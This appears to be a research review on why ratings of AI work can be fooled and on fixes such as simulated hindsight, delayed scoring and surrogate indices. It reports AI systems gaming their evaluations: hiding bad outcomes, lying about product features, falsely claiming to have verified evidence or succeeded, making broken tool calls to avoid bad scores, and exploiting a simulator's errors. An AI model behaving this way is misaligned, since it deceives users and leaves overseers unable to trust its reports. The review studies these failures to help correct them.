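If the agent that gets the best scores is not the one that does the best work, it has a higher average score but a lower true value than the agent that does. The rater's average overestimation minus average underestimation, $E^+ - E^-$, must therefore be larger for the top-scoring agent. Either the rater overestimates its work more, which Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation, or the rater underestimates it less because the agent has given up some real value to look good, which they call overjustification. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the rater.

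The raters in the model are consistent in how they weigh what they see, so real raters could do worse. In another of the paper's examples, the agent learns to hide bad luck and spend effort revealing good luck. A reviewer who tries to judge an agent fairly by its results may therefore see a record that the agent has selected.

### Scoring long agent transcripts

Agents now produce long transcripts that record every search, command and message. A judge could read a whole transcript, but may rely on the agent's closing message instead.

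Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, built a simulated customer-support desk and inserted faults into correct transcripts. In one type of fault, the agent issues a refund without checking that the customer is eligible, then sends the same polite reply as in the correct transcript. An AI judge that saw only the customer's request and the reply could not distinguish transcripts with such hidden faults from correct ones. It flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty transcripts, depending on the type of fault, but it flagged the matching correct transcripts just as often.

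When Mohammadi gave the same judge the full transcript and told it to check each step, it caught all 200 hidden faults and raised no false alarms on 100 correct transcripts. A judge that saw every step but was told to assess only the reply caught noticeably fewer, so the instructions mattered as well as the transcript. The step-by-step judge was poor at checking the reply itself and usually missed promises the agent had no authority to make. Mohammadi used small models and artificial faults, so these rates may not hold for stronger judges or for agents' own mistakes.

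Confident language also sways AI judges. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) covers agents that report success when they have failed. On one set of tasks, AI judges took a confident closing message as evidence that the work was done. On another, the agents wrote no closing messages, and the judges instead took long and complex sequences of actions as a sign of success. The best judge on that second set scored 0.54 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgment scores 1. *BabelJudge* (2026) also lists a preference for longer transcripts among the biases that affect AI judges of agents.

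A correct final answer can distract a judge from other errors. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes a research agent that found the right essay title but falsely stated that it had independently verified all the evidence. Many of the AI judges reported no errors.

AI judges can also be too strict. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) compares their verdicts with experts' on agents that carry out tasks on websites. The general-purpose language models recognized only 35 to 65% of the successful runs, and 11 to 23% of the runs they approved had actually failed. Kev-4B, a small model that gives quick yes-or-no decisions, recognized 88% of the successes, but about 35% of the runs it approved had failed. Training on the general-purpose models' verdicts would leave many successful runs unrewarded, while training on Kev-4B's would reward failure more often.

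Letting a judge check the facts for itself doesn't fully solve the problem either. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), an agent moved 200 rows of data to a new database. The judge confirmed that all 200 had arrived and gave a score of 0.99. When the judge read a false warning from a supposed expert before checking, it still confirmed all 200 rows but lowered the score to 0.70 and failed the run.

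People struggle with transcripts too. In three user studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants checking an agent's work missed small errors with large effects. A new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but it didn't make their final judgments meaningfully more accurate. Seeing the structure of the work may help with some errors. In *From Review to Reuse* (2026), an agent read a set of existing reviews but didn't use them to filter out old ones. This was hard to notice in the finished spreadsheet, but a diagram of the agent's steps showed the missing connection.

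None of these studies tests end bias. A closing message comes last, but it makes a claim about the whole job. There seems to be no published test of end bias on agent transcripts, although one wouldn't be hard to run. Researchers could move the one bad hour in a transcript from the beginning to the end, keep the result the same, and see whether the score falls.

Two related findings don't settle the matter. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) reports a strong "recency bias" in AI judges, but here that means they prefer answers with recent dates. *Enjoy Your Talk* (2026) cites research by Gooding and Grefenstette (2025) in which the early turns of a conversation had a disproportionate effect on how good it seemed. If that also applies to agents' work, evaluators might give too much weight to the beginning rather than the end.

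### Attempted fixes

After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI promised to test for flattery before each launch, to let doubts about a model's behavior block a release even when user trials look good, and to take its expert testers more seriously. These changes address the launch decision, since the testers had noticed something that didn't show up in the ratings. OpenAI gave no figure in either of its accounts for how much the changes reduced flattery.

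Williams and colleagues tested two fixes in their simulations. The first was to mix ordinary safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up to 75% of the data, they didn't reduce harmful behavior by much. They did improve the model's scores on standard safety tests, so a developer who relied on those tests might have thought the problem was solved.

The second fix was to have another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before training. The researchers tried four versions of this filter, which often helped, but none was clearly the best. In the booking test, filtering stopped the assistant from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the assistant learned to discourage people from booking at all, for example by asking a leading question about the weather in New York. The filter detected plain lies more easily than this kind of question, so conversations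 with the leading question stayed in the training data and received good ratings.

Developers might also try to detect a misleading model from its internal activity. Wen and colleagues tested a detector that had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on their own models. The critique of their training setup applies here too, but the result is still a reason not to rely on detectors tested only on deliberately corrupted models.

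Lang and colleagues tried to correct the scores instead. A developer who knows what the rater can see, and what the rater will assume about the rest, can infer the rater's values from the ratings. In four small simulated cases, the corrected method found the best behavior in three, and ordinary training found it in none. The researchers attributed one of the three successes to luck, because the ratings in that case fit several sets of values. In the fourth case, the agent kept hiding its errors even with the corrected method.

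The correction also requires the developer to know the rater's beliefs. Small mistakes about these beliefs do little harm if the ratings contain enough information to identify what the rater values. But Lang and colleagues could specify the beliefs exactly only because they simulated the rater. Real raters differ from one another, and few have a definite belief about every file and command they haven't seen.

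## Does showing evaluators simulated consequences before they score improve the trained model?

Showing evaluators simulated consequences improved the trained model in the one task where researchers have tested it closely. Liang and colleagues trained shopping chatbots on ratings that simulated customers gave after finding out what they had bought, instead of straight after the chat. Real people who used these chatbots got far fewer false answers and bought more suitable products. But the product data already showed whether each purchase was a good one, so the simulator hardly had to predict anything. In a harder task that required a simulator to predict the results of experiments, training exploited the simulator's mistakes until the simulator's rankings were worse than chance.

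### Rating the chatbot after the purchase

Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation adds steps to ordinary RLHF between the conversation and the rating. A user asks the AI for advice and then decides what to do. A world model, which predicts how a situation will develop, simulates what follows from that decision. The evaluator rates the AI's help only after this simulation, and the rest of training stays the same. Liang and colleagues simulate the results because exposing real people to the consequences of bad advice would raise practical and ethical problems.

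Suppose the online shop's patch A saves 200,000 page copies a day at 50 kilobytes each, and the disk has 900 gigabytes free. The copies use 10 gigabytes a day, so a simulator that calculated this would report a full disk on day 90. A reviewer who read that report before scoring would be unlikely to approve the patch.

### Keeping the AI's claims out of the simulation

Any score given when the conversation ends, at step $k$, has to rest on an estimate of the true utility $U$. Liang and colleagues define two:

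$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s_k \sim b}\,[U], \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s_k \sim W}\,[U]$$

The foresight and hindsight values are both averages of $U$ over the possible states of the world, $s_k$. The foresight value weights each state by the evaluator's beliefs after the conversation, $b$, while the hindsight value uses the world model's probabilities, $W$. In both, the user's later actions can depend on the conversation. For example, a customer who hears that a TV is suitable may buy it.

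In one of their scenarios, a customer needs a TV with 8K resolution, but all three available TVs have only 4K. A chatbot trained on immediate scores claims that two of them have 8K, and the customer buys one. A suitable purchase is worth 1, an unsuitable one −1, and no purchase 0. If the customer is 90% sure the claim is true, the foresight value of the lie is $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times (-1) = 0.8$. An honest answer leads to no purchase and is worth 0, so immediate scoring rewards the lie. When a world model with the correct product data simulates the outcome, the lie is worth −1, so hindsight scoring rewards honesty.

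Showing evaluators simulated consequences works only if the simulated outcome doesn't depend on what the AI told the user. When the world model is a language model, the developer can leave the conversation out of its prompt. If the conversation were included and led the world model to give the false claim a probability of $w$, the lie would be worth $2w - 1$, so training would favor it again once $w$ was above one half.

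The condition is easy to meet for a chatbot that only gives advice, because its words don't change the TV. It is harder for the shop's coding agent, because the simulator has to read the patch to predict what it will do to the disk. The developer could strip out the agent's notes about how safe the patch is, but training could still favor code whose flaws the simulator misses.

### How far ahead the simulation has to run

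A simulation that stopped after 60 days would miss the full disk on day 90. Liang and colleagues prove a theorem about how much such a cutoff can matter. If an evaluator compares two outputs after seeing $N$ steps of consequences, the probability of preferring the first lies within the range

$$\sigma\!\left(\beta\left(\Delta R \pm \frac{\gamma^{N+1}(\bar r - \underline r)}{1-\gamma}\right)\right)$$

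Here $\Delta R$ is the difference in value between the two outputs over the whole future, and $\sigma$ turns a difference into a probability, as in the Bradley–Terry formula. The parameter $\beta$ measures how reliably the evaluator picks the better output, $\gamma$ is the discount, and $\bar r$ and $\underline r$ are the highest and lowest values a single step can have. The fraction is the most the unseen future could change the comparison, and it shrinks as $N$ grows.

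If each step is one day, the discount factor is 0.99, and daily values range from 0 to 1, the unseen future could change the comparison by up to 99 points with no hindsight, 54 points with 60 days of hindsight, and 2.5 points with a year. These are worst cases, and most decisions would need much less hindsight.

The theorem assumes that the value of each step is bounded, that later steps count for less, and that the evaluator makes random mistakes but has no consistent bias. An evaluator with end bias violates the last assumption, and that bias can distort the score more when the simulated record is longer. The theorem supports the claim that longer hindsight helps, but because it has no term for errors in the simulation, it doesn't show that simulated hindsight works as well as real hindsight.

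### What happened in the simulated shop

In the main experiments, the chatbots were versions of two small language models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. The chatbot knew the features of three products and the customer didn't. Each product had eight features, which could be present, absent or unspecified. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer. It talked to the chatbots of two stores, decided what to buy at each, and picked the store with the better service. Liang and colleagues collected 10,000 of these choices to train each chatbot.

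True utility follows the scoring in the TV example, with an adjustment for customers who want the cheapest suitable product. Their score is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price they paid. For example, if the two 8K TVs cost $1,438 and $1,860, buying the more expensive one scores 0.77. A fixed rule calculates these scores from the product data, so they don't depend on an AI judge's opinion of the chatbot.

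The table shows the results for Llama-2-7B. Both measures run from −1 to 1.

| Training method | What customers knew when they scored | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a reward model | The chat only | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| With a reward model | The outcome, simulated by the larger model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| With a reward model | The outcome, simulated by the chatbot's own base model | 0.49 | 0.12 |
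| Directly on comparisons | The chat only | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| Directly on comparisons | The outcome, simulated by the larger model | 0.35 | 0.18 |

Immediate scoring produced almost perfect satisfaction and very poor purchases. If every customer had bought something and price hadn't mattered, a true utility of −0.71 would mean that more than 85% bought an unsuitable product. Hindsight scoring made the average positive, but 0.18 is only slightly better than never shopping at all. (The best possible average is below 1, because some scenarios contain no suitable product.)

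### The test with real shoppers

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people to use two versions of Llama-3-8B, one trained by RLHF on immediate scores and the other with simulated hindsight. In each of 10 scenarios, 10 people used each chatbot. Each participant had a requirement for the product, such as 8K resolution. They could ask about the feature or the price, decided whether to buy, and rated the chatbot. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, rated the chatbot again, and chose to keep or return the product.

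| Measure | RLHF | Hindsight simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The first row may matter most to a developer, because people rated the two chatbots almost equally before they learned the outcome. A company that looked only at immediate ratings would have had no reason to choose the chatbot trained with hindsight, which gave no false information, over the RLHF chatbot, which gave false information in 80% of the scenarios.

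Liang and colleagues report a p-value of $4 \times 10^{-8}$ for the difference in true utility, which matches a calculation that treats all 100 users of each chatbot as independent. But the chatbots' answers were generated in advance, so people in the same scenario could read the same false claim, and one bad answer could lower ten people's scores. This makes the study closer to a test of ten scenarios than of 200 separate conversations. The hindsight version did better in most scenarios, so the improvement is probably real, but the evidence is much weaker than the p-value suggests.

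These participants were the first humans involved, since an AI customer had made all the choices used in training. Liang and colleagues checked whether it had chosen as people would by giving ten of the training scenarios to 30 people each. The AI customer preferred the same store as the majority in all ten, and 95% of its actions matched people's. This is encouraging, but ten matches out of ten would happen about 5% of the time even if the true rate of agreement were only 74%.

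Simulated customers may be less reliable in more open-ended tasks. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) found that models only instructed to act as users were less realistic than models trained for the role. Training a simulator on users' ratings alone gave the best feedback but the least realistic conversations. Adding users' thoughts and comments made the simulator more realistic but its feedback somewhat worse. Hindsight simulation needs both realistic behavior and good feedback, because the simulated user's decisions determine which consequences the evaluator sees.

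### Does the honesty carry over?

Liang and colleagues trained the models on shopping alone, then tested them on other tasks. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out common falsehoods, the RLHF models did worse than the original models and the hindsight models did better. They also used HaluEval, in which a model judges whether a given answer contains made-up information. The table shows the share of correct verdicts for Llama-3-8B.

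| Version | Question answering | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| RLHF | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| Hindsight simulation | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.60 |

Hindsight training improved on the original model by only one to four percentage points, and the verdicts are yes or no, so none of the versions did much better than guessing. RLHF had a larger effect, lowering the model's score by seven points on two of the three tasks. The transfer results are therefore stronger evidence that immediate scoring harms the model outside the task than that hindsight makes a model generally more honest.

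*Machine Bullshit* (2025), a later paper, also supports that diagnosis. It uses the same shopping data, along with political questions and 2,400 scenarios for 100 AI assistants, and finds that RLHF makes models considerably more indifferent to whether their statements are true. Asking a model to reason step by step before answering didn't solve this and increased empty rhetoric and paltering (misleading people with true statements).

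Liang and colleagues report that hindsight simulation also improved chatbots that recommend restaurants and online courses, in the final version of their paper, which appeared at a computational linguistics conference in July 2026. These tasks have the same structure as the shopping task, with a price and eight features that are present, absent or unspecified. The new results make it less likely that the improvement depends on something peculiar to shopping, but the tasks don't test harder consequences. No independent team seems to have repeated the experiment or tried it on a much larger model.

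### A missing fact or a missing forecast?

Liang and colleagues present hindsight as a way to correct evaluators' poor forecasts. In the shopping task, however, the customer's forecast is wrong because the customer doesn't know that the TV has 4K resolution, which is already true during the chat. Showing the evaluator the product data right away might have worked just as well, without a simulation. An experiment comparing the two would show how much of the benefit comes from the simulation.

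This makes the method look much like Healy and Lenz's remedy for end bias, which was to show voters the growth figure for the whole term. Both give evaluators information they would want to use but don't have. The growth figure is true, and anyone can check it by adding up the yearly figures. The simulated result of buying a TV is almost as reliable, because the product data confirms it. But a simulated outage three months from now is only a prediction, and the reviewer can't check it before scoring.

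Even a correct result can leave out information the evaluator needs. In an example from Liang and colleagues, a customer wants the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models have them, at $950 and $770. The chatbot trained with hindsight mentioned only the $950 model and called it the only suitable option. The customer bought it and got adjustable racks, so the outcome didn't show that they had overspent by $180. In this version of the method, called partial hindsight, the evaluator doesn't see how the other options would have turned out. Liang and colleagues also tested a version that reveals everything, but nobody has that information outside a simulation.

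Partial hindsight can also miss a chatbot that talks people out of good purchases. Participants in the human study who bought nothing received no further information, so they couldn't learn that a suitable product had been available. Williams and colleagues' booking assistant learned to discourage bookings after a filter stopped it from lying about them, and partial hindsight might not catch that behavior either.

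### When the simulator is wrong

Liang and colleagues argue that an inaccurate simulator does limited harm because its errors don't depend on what the AI says, so the AI gains nothing by trying to manipulate them. Their test with the chatbot's own base model, Llama-2-7B, as the simulator fits this argument. It simulated outcomes less accurately than the larger model, but true utility fell only from 0.18 to 0.12. The test was easy, though, because a purchase has a simple result.

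A simulation error can mislead training even if nobody introduced it deliberately. Suppose the coding agent writes patch A because the underlying model tends to overlook files that pile up. If the same model simulates the next three months, it will probably overlook them again and show no disk problems. The reviewer might then approve the patch with more confidence than before seeing the simulation.

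A different simulator might not make the same mistake, but it would make others, and the model being trained can learn to exploit them. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to propose changes to how other language models are built and trained. They estimated that running real tests of every proposal would cost more than $16 million, so they used another model to predict how much each proposal would help, based on the results of 100 real experiments. Its predictions served as the score. There was no separate evaluator, so the study tests only the simulator's part of the process.

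Early in training, the simulator picked the better of two proposals 72% of the time. By the end, this had fallen to 37%, worse than chance. Training had shifted the proposals toward those the simulator overrated. For example, proposals to change the training of a small model called NanoChat rose from 30% of the relevant total to 79%. For one such change, the simulator predicted a gain of 0.7 to 1.25, but the actual effect was a loss of 1.46.

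Lin and colleagues limited the problem by pausing periodically to run real experiments on the proposals with the highest predicted gains, then gave the results to the simulator. Its accuracy then stayed at 61% or above, and the share of NanoChat training proposals fell to 8%. During one long stretch of training, only 69 real results were enough to support scores for more than 14,000 proposals, or about one in 200. Testing randomly chosen proposals instead of those with the highest predicted gains cut the final model's average improvement by more than a third.

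A fixed simulator given 200 real results at the start still improved the model. The trained model's proposals helped on average, whereas the untrained model's had done harm. The simulator's errors built up as training went on, so a fixed simulator may be fairly safe for a short training run, but a long one needs real results along the way. To get them, the shop would take the patches with the best simulated records, run them for three months, and correct the simulator wherever a disk filled up.

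Even an accurate simulator can mislead an evaluator who sees only one possible future. Suppose a patch gains the shop 1 point in 90% of futures and loses it 100 points in the other 10%, when traffic surges and the disk fills. On average the patch loses 9.1 points, so leaving the code alone would be better. But an evaluator who sees one simulated future at a time will prefer the patch in nine comparisons out of ten. A reward model fitted to those choices would score the patch about 2.2 points higher than leaving the code alone. Showing the evaluator 20 simulated futures at once, including the bad ones, would largely avoid this error.

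### Consequences that nobody can look up

When a user asks whether to apologize to a friend, the outcome of the advice is harder to judge than the resolution of a TV. *Position* (2026), which calls for language models optimized for users' well-being, points out that the answer people want to hear in such conversations is often not the one that serves them best. It cites Luettgau and colleagues (2025), who found that people readily took personal advice from AI assistants but were no better off for it. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) addresses even slower effects, such as what relying on AI does to people's thinking skills, relationships and sense of agency.

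Simulating these effects is difficult for two reasons. The simulator would have to predict how a friendship develops over months, with little data to correct its predictions. Somebody would also have to decide what counts as a good result. Liang and colleagues could write a formula for the value of a TV, but if a user ends up with fewer friends and less stress, nobody can use a product list to determine whether that is an improvement.

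*Beyond Reactive Safety* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that takes a draft answer and lists events that might follow if people acted on it, then events that might follow from those. The system labels each event by likelihood, timing and severity, and describes how affected groups, such as small business owners, would react. The model uses these descriptions to revise its answer. Sun and colleagues then trained models on the revised answers, so that the models would give safer advice without running the simulation each time.

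On three sets of safety questions, an AI judge, GPT-4o, preferred the revised answers to the best of several ordinary drafts in 95%, 77% and 52% of cases. But it compared the answers right after reading them, so this is another immediate score. The score shows that the revised answers looked safer, but it can't show that the predicted events would have happened or that the revised advice would have prevented them.

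Sun and colleagues compare a simulation with real events in one case. They gave the system a plan to make cars detect emissions tests and run more cleanly during them, without naming Volkswagen or giving a date. The system predicted investigations and public outrage, both of which had followed the real scandal in 2015. But the case is so famous that the model's training data may well have included the outcome. About 72% of the errors the researchers found in the simulated chains of events were events that didn't plausibly follow from the ones before. The researchers also acknowledge that the system doesn't properly model how uncertain each chain is.

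A better test would use advice whose results can't be in the simulator's training data. Researchers could record a few thousand personal decisions, have the simulator predict how each would turn out, and ask the same people six months later what happened.

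## What is gained and lost by waiting for real results before scoring?

Delayed evaluation means waiting to score an action until its real consequences have had time to appear. A reviewer who waits 90 days to score the online shop's patch sees the full disk and doesn't need a forecast or a simulator. However, the developer learns slowly, from noisy results, about a version of the model that may no longer be in use. Early measures can sometimes predict late results well enough to shorten the wait, as they did for a job-training program in California. But those predictions may stop working once a developer trains a model to score well on the early measures.

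### Four rounds a year

A developer has to see how an updated model behaves before correcting it again, so a 90-day wait allows only about four successive rounds of training a year. Cursor, which can retrain its coding agent every five hours, could complete about 1,750.

A developer could still update the model weekly by starting a new batch every week without waiting for the previous one. But each score would describe a version about 13 updates old. Researchers call such data off-policy, while on-policy data comes from the current version of the model. Jackson and colleagues give avoiding off-policy data as one reason for Cursor's short cycle. Their scores are so noisy that they need large batches even with on-policy data. They expect off-policy data to make training harder and more likely to push a behavior past the point where it helps.

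The standard correction is to give more weight to old outputs that the new model would produce more often. If $\pi_{\text{old}}(a)$ and $\pi_{\text{new}}(a)$ are the two versions' probabilities of taking action $a$, the new version's average score is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[r(a)] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\!\left[\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a)}\, r(a)\right]$$

Suppose the old coding agent saved page copies to disk in 1% of its patches, and the new one does so in 50%. Among 10,000 old patches, only about 100 saved copies. Each must count 50 times in the estimate for the new agent, so those 100 patches determine half of it. If the new agent does something the old one never did, the old scores contain no information about it.

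Some results never arrive. Suppose 100 shops install the patch, 20 have an outage, and 10 of those 20 cancel their contracts without explaining why. The developer has results from 90 shops, 10 of which had an outage, and estimates an outage rate of 11% when the true rate is 20%.

Training can make this worse, because a model can learn to produce cases that nobody scores. Cursor used to discard any example in which its agent, Composer, made an invalid call to a tool, such as a command for reading files. Jackson and colleagues report that Composer began making broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because it then avoided a bad score. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that edits were becoming rarer and changed the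 reward. A developer who waited 90 days for results before scoring could have noticed the drop in edits just as quickly, but might have needed another three months to find out whether the new reward led to better results.

A long wait also makes it harder to trace a result to one action. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company where the average active developer opened about 44 pull requests (proposed code changes) in April 2026. A team of ten working at that rate would open about 1,300 in 90 days, and any of them might have contributed to an outage at the end. An engineer can find out which program filled a disk by looking at the files on it, but a 2% fall in sales leaves no similar evidence of its cause.

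### How many cases a late result takes

To measure an effect on sales, the developer could install the patch in some shops, chosen at random, and compare them with the rest. A common rule of thumb for the number of cases needed in each group is

$$n \approx \frac{16\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the outcome and $\delta$ is the size of the effect. This gives about an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations takes about 400 cases per group, and detecting one of 0.05 takes about 6,400.

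Waiting can easily make an effect smaller relative to the variation between shops. Suppose the patch raises revenue by 0.2 standard deviations in the first week. By the third month, promotions and new products may have made revenue vary four times as much from shop to shop. The same gain in dollars is then only 0.05 standard deviations, and the developer needs 16 times as many shops to detect it. If 100 suitable shops sign up each week, recruiting both groups takes almost two and a half years instead of eight weeks.

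This limit rarely affects immediate scores. Cursor also has a code-completion model, Tab, which Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain train on whether users accept its suggestions. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, so 12,800 requests arrive in about three seconds.

Rare failures also take many cases to detect. If a patch raises the share of shops that have an outage from 1% to 2%, the developer needs about 2,400 shops per group to see the difference. A handful is enough if the patch fills every disk. A developer who wants to know whether an update improved late results needs roughly the numbers that the rule gives. Training doesn't need a reliable answer to each comparison, because it averages over many noisy scores.

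### Legislators with longer terms

Voters delay their evaluation when they elect politicians for longer terms. In classic economic models by Barro and Ferejohn, longer terms make politicians work less because they face voters less often. Dal Bó and Rossi (2008), in *Term Length and Political Performance*, found that politicians in Argentina worked more when their terms were longer.

When Argentina returned to democracy in 1983, voters elected all 254 members of the lower house at once. To resume electing half the house every two years, officials held a public lottery that gave half the members two-year terms and the other half four-year terms. Dal Bó and Rossi compared the two groups during their first two years, when both were in office.

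Members with four-year terms worked harder than those with two-year terms on all six measures, although not every difference was statistically significant. *Term Length and the Effort of Politicians in Argentina*, a summary by J-PAL, a network of researchers who run policy experiments, reports that two-year members attended 50.8% of committee meetings and four-year members attended 6.3 percentage points more. The four-year members also got about 95% more bills passed and scored 0.21 standard deviations higher on an index that combined the measures. In a similar lottery among 71 senators in 2001, the difference was 0.46 standard deviations.

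Dal Bó and Rossi think legislators work harder when they expect to stay in office long enough to benefit. Bills took an average of 327 days to pass after introduction, and only 25% of House members won re-election, so a member with a two-year term had little time to benefit. Term length made less difference to the effort of members in safe seats, who could expect to stay anyway. Campaigning explains the results less well, because senators with six-year terms worked harder than those with four-year terms in the first two years, when neither group was campaigning.

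American evidence is more mixed. Arkansas, Illinois and Texas put every state senate seat up for election after redrawing their districts, and then use lotteries to decide which seats have two-year terms and which have four-year terms. Titiunik (2016), in *Drawing Your Senator from a Jar*, compared the two groups:

| State and year | Votes missed, two-year terms | Votes missed, four-year terms | Bills introduced, two-year terms | Bills introduced, four-year terms |
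|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, 1993 and 1995 | 4.5% | 2.4% | 50.2 | 50.7 |
| Texas, 2003 | 2.9% | 1.1% | 60.1 | 76.9 |
| Arkansas, 2003 | 3.1% | 3.7% | 20.6 | 30.7 |
| Illinois, 2003 | 11.1% | 10.7% | 80.0 | 67.6 |

The differences in missed votes in Texas and in bills in Arkansas were statistically significant, and all favored longer terms. In Texas, senators in 1993 didn't learn the length of their terms until almost three months into the session. The two groups missed votes at similar rates before the draw, and the gap appeared only afterwards.

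Titiunik suggests that senators with short terms may lose time to campaigning. This is possible, but the Texas and Arkansas sessions ended about a year and a half before the next election, so the Argentine explanation may fit at least as well.

Senators with short terms didn't vote noticeably closer to their districts' views than those with long terms, though they should have if frequent elections kept them in line. But the samples were small, so a moderate effect could easily have gone unnoticed. Titiunik considers them large enough to detect effects above 0.6 or 0.7 standard deviations, while the rule of thumb puts the threshold at about one standard deviation for groups of 17.

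These studies measured legislators' activity, which is visible at once, but not whether longer terms led to better laws. Dal Bó and Rossi mention that one legislator, Domingo Purita, introduced 123 bills and got one passed, while another, Jesús Rodríguez, introduced a single bill and got it passed. We can't tell from these counts which of them did more for voters.

A longer term both delays the voters' judgment and gives the legislator more time to enjoy the rewards of earlier work. Delaying a coding agent's score changes only when it is judged. The lotteries are therefore weak evidence about AI, although they count against the idea that agents always slack off when judgment is further away.

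### Predicting late results from early ones

A developer may not need to wait for the disk to fill. After 30 days, patch A has already used 300 of the 900 free gigabytes, a clear warning. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) sets out a general method for using early outcomes this way.

The method combines two sets of data. One comes from an experiment and shows who received a treatment and what happened to them early on. The other contains older records of people's early and late outcomes, and doesn't need to show who received the treatment. The researchers use the older records to estimate the surrogate index,

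$$\mu(s, x) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid S = s,\, X = x]$$

which is the late outcome $Y$ that one would expect for somebody with early outcomes $s$ and background $x$. They then calculate the index for everyone in the experiment. The difference between the treated and untreated groups' averages is the predicted long-term effect.

In the simplest case, this means multiplying the treatment's effect on each early outcome by that outcome's usual link to the late one, and adding the results. Suppose the shop's old records show that each extra gigabyte of disk use per day in the first week goes with half an hour more downtime over the next three months, and each extra percentage point of failed page loads goes with two extra hours. Patch A adds 10 gigabytes a day and cuts failed page loads by one percentage point. The index predicts $10 \times 0.5 - 1 \times 2 = 3$ extra hours of downtime.

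The key assumption, called surrogacy, is that the early outcomes capture everything about the treatment that matters later:

$$W \perp Y \mid S, X$$

Once you know someone's early outcomes and background, knowing whether they received the treatment, $W$, must not help you predict the late outcome. The same early outcomes must also lead to the same late ones in both the older records and the experiment. Finally, the experiment must be fair, which random assignment ensures.

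Athey and colleagues tested the method on GAIN, a program from the 1980s that helped Californians on welfare find work. A randomized trial in Riverside had shown that the program raised average employment by 6.4 percentage points over nine years. To see whether the method could reproduce that result, they hid Riverside's later outcomes and tried to predict them from the early ones, using records from Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego to link early outcomes to later ones.

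With a year and a half of early data, the index predicted a gain of 6.1 points. Assuming that the program's large early effect would last gave 11.7, which was too high because the effect faded. The index also had a standard error 35% smaller than the direct estimate from all nine years, since it filtered out some of the luck in people's later careers. But it needed enough early data, and with only three months it predicted a gain of 1.1 points.

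The test is encouraging, but one of the assumptions failed. People in Riverside worked about 1.1 points less over the nine years than people elsewhere with the same early outcomes and background. The prediction still held, perhaps because an error that affects the treated and untreated groups equally cancels out when you subtract one group's result from the other's. Athey and colleagues also calculated that, without the surrogacy assumption, the true effect could be anywhere from a loss of 18.6 points to a gain of 12.4.

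Hidden causes are another risk. Careful shop owners may keep their disks clear and also avoid outages for unrelated reasons, which would make a clear disk look more protective in the old records than it is. According to *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (Hung and Chen, 2026), the standard method fails when there are such hidden causes. The paper proposes a version that corrects for them with measurable stand-ins for the missing information.

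### Why training on the index can break it

Athey and colleagues give the example of an online advertiser who uses clicks to predict purchases. In past data from informative ads, people who clicked were more likely to buy. A clickbait ad then gets many clicks from people with no interest in the product, so the prediction fails.

The surrogate index didn't exist when the Riverside program ran, so nobody running the program was trying to raise it. But a developer who uses the index as a training score rewards whatever raises it, even if the long-term result is no better. For example, if the shop's index counts disk use in the first week, a patch that starts saving copies in the second week looks harmless, but it still fills the disk, on day 97 instead of day 90. The agent doesn't have to plan this, because training reinforces any such patch it happens to write.

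This breaks the surrogacy assumption, because the first week no longer captures what the patch does later. The old records also become a poor guide, because an earlier agent wrote those patches without this incentive. Athey and colleagues suggest adding more early measures, such as the time people spend on the advertiser's website after a click. This leaves fewer loopholes, but a model in training gets many chances to find the ones that remain.

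The developer could follow some new patches for the full 90 days and use the results to keep correcting the index, as with Lin and colleagues' simulator. Or the developer could train the agent on other scores and use the index only to choose between a few finished versions. Choosing among five versions gives the agent much less opportunity to exploit errors in the index than training on it thousands of times.

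### Do early and late measures of AI's work agree?

In June 2025, an executive at the company that He and colleagues studied asked its engineers to use AI to double their output of code changes within a year. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes fell slightly, though it might have risen if the extra changes had been careless. In the two weeks after an AI-written change went in, its author was no more likely to start a bug fix than a new feature.

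He and colleagues warn that these checks miss defects, outages and code that is hard to maintain. The shop's patch would easily have passed the two-week check. Somebody also has to notice a bad change before reversing it, and the share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. Bug fixes per developer grew by an estimated 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. The researchers had no bug reports, so they couldn't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old code or new AI-written code. Their results make a sudden collapse in quality unlikely, but provide little evidence about slow damage.

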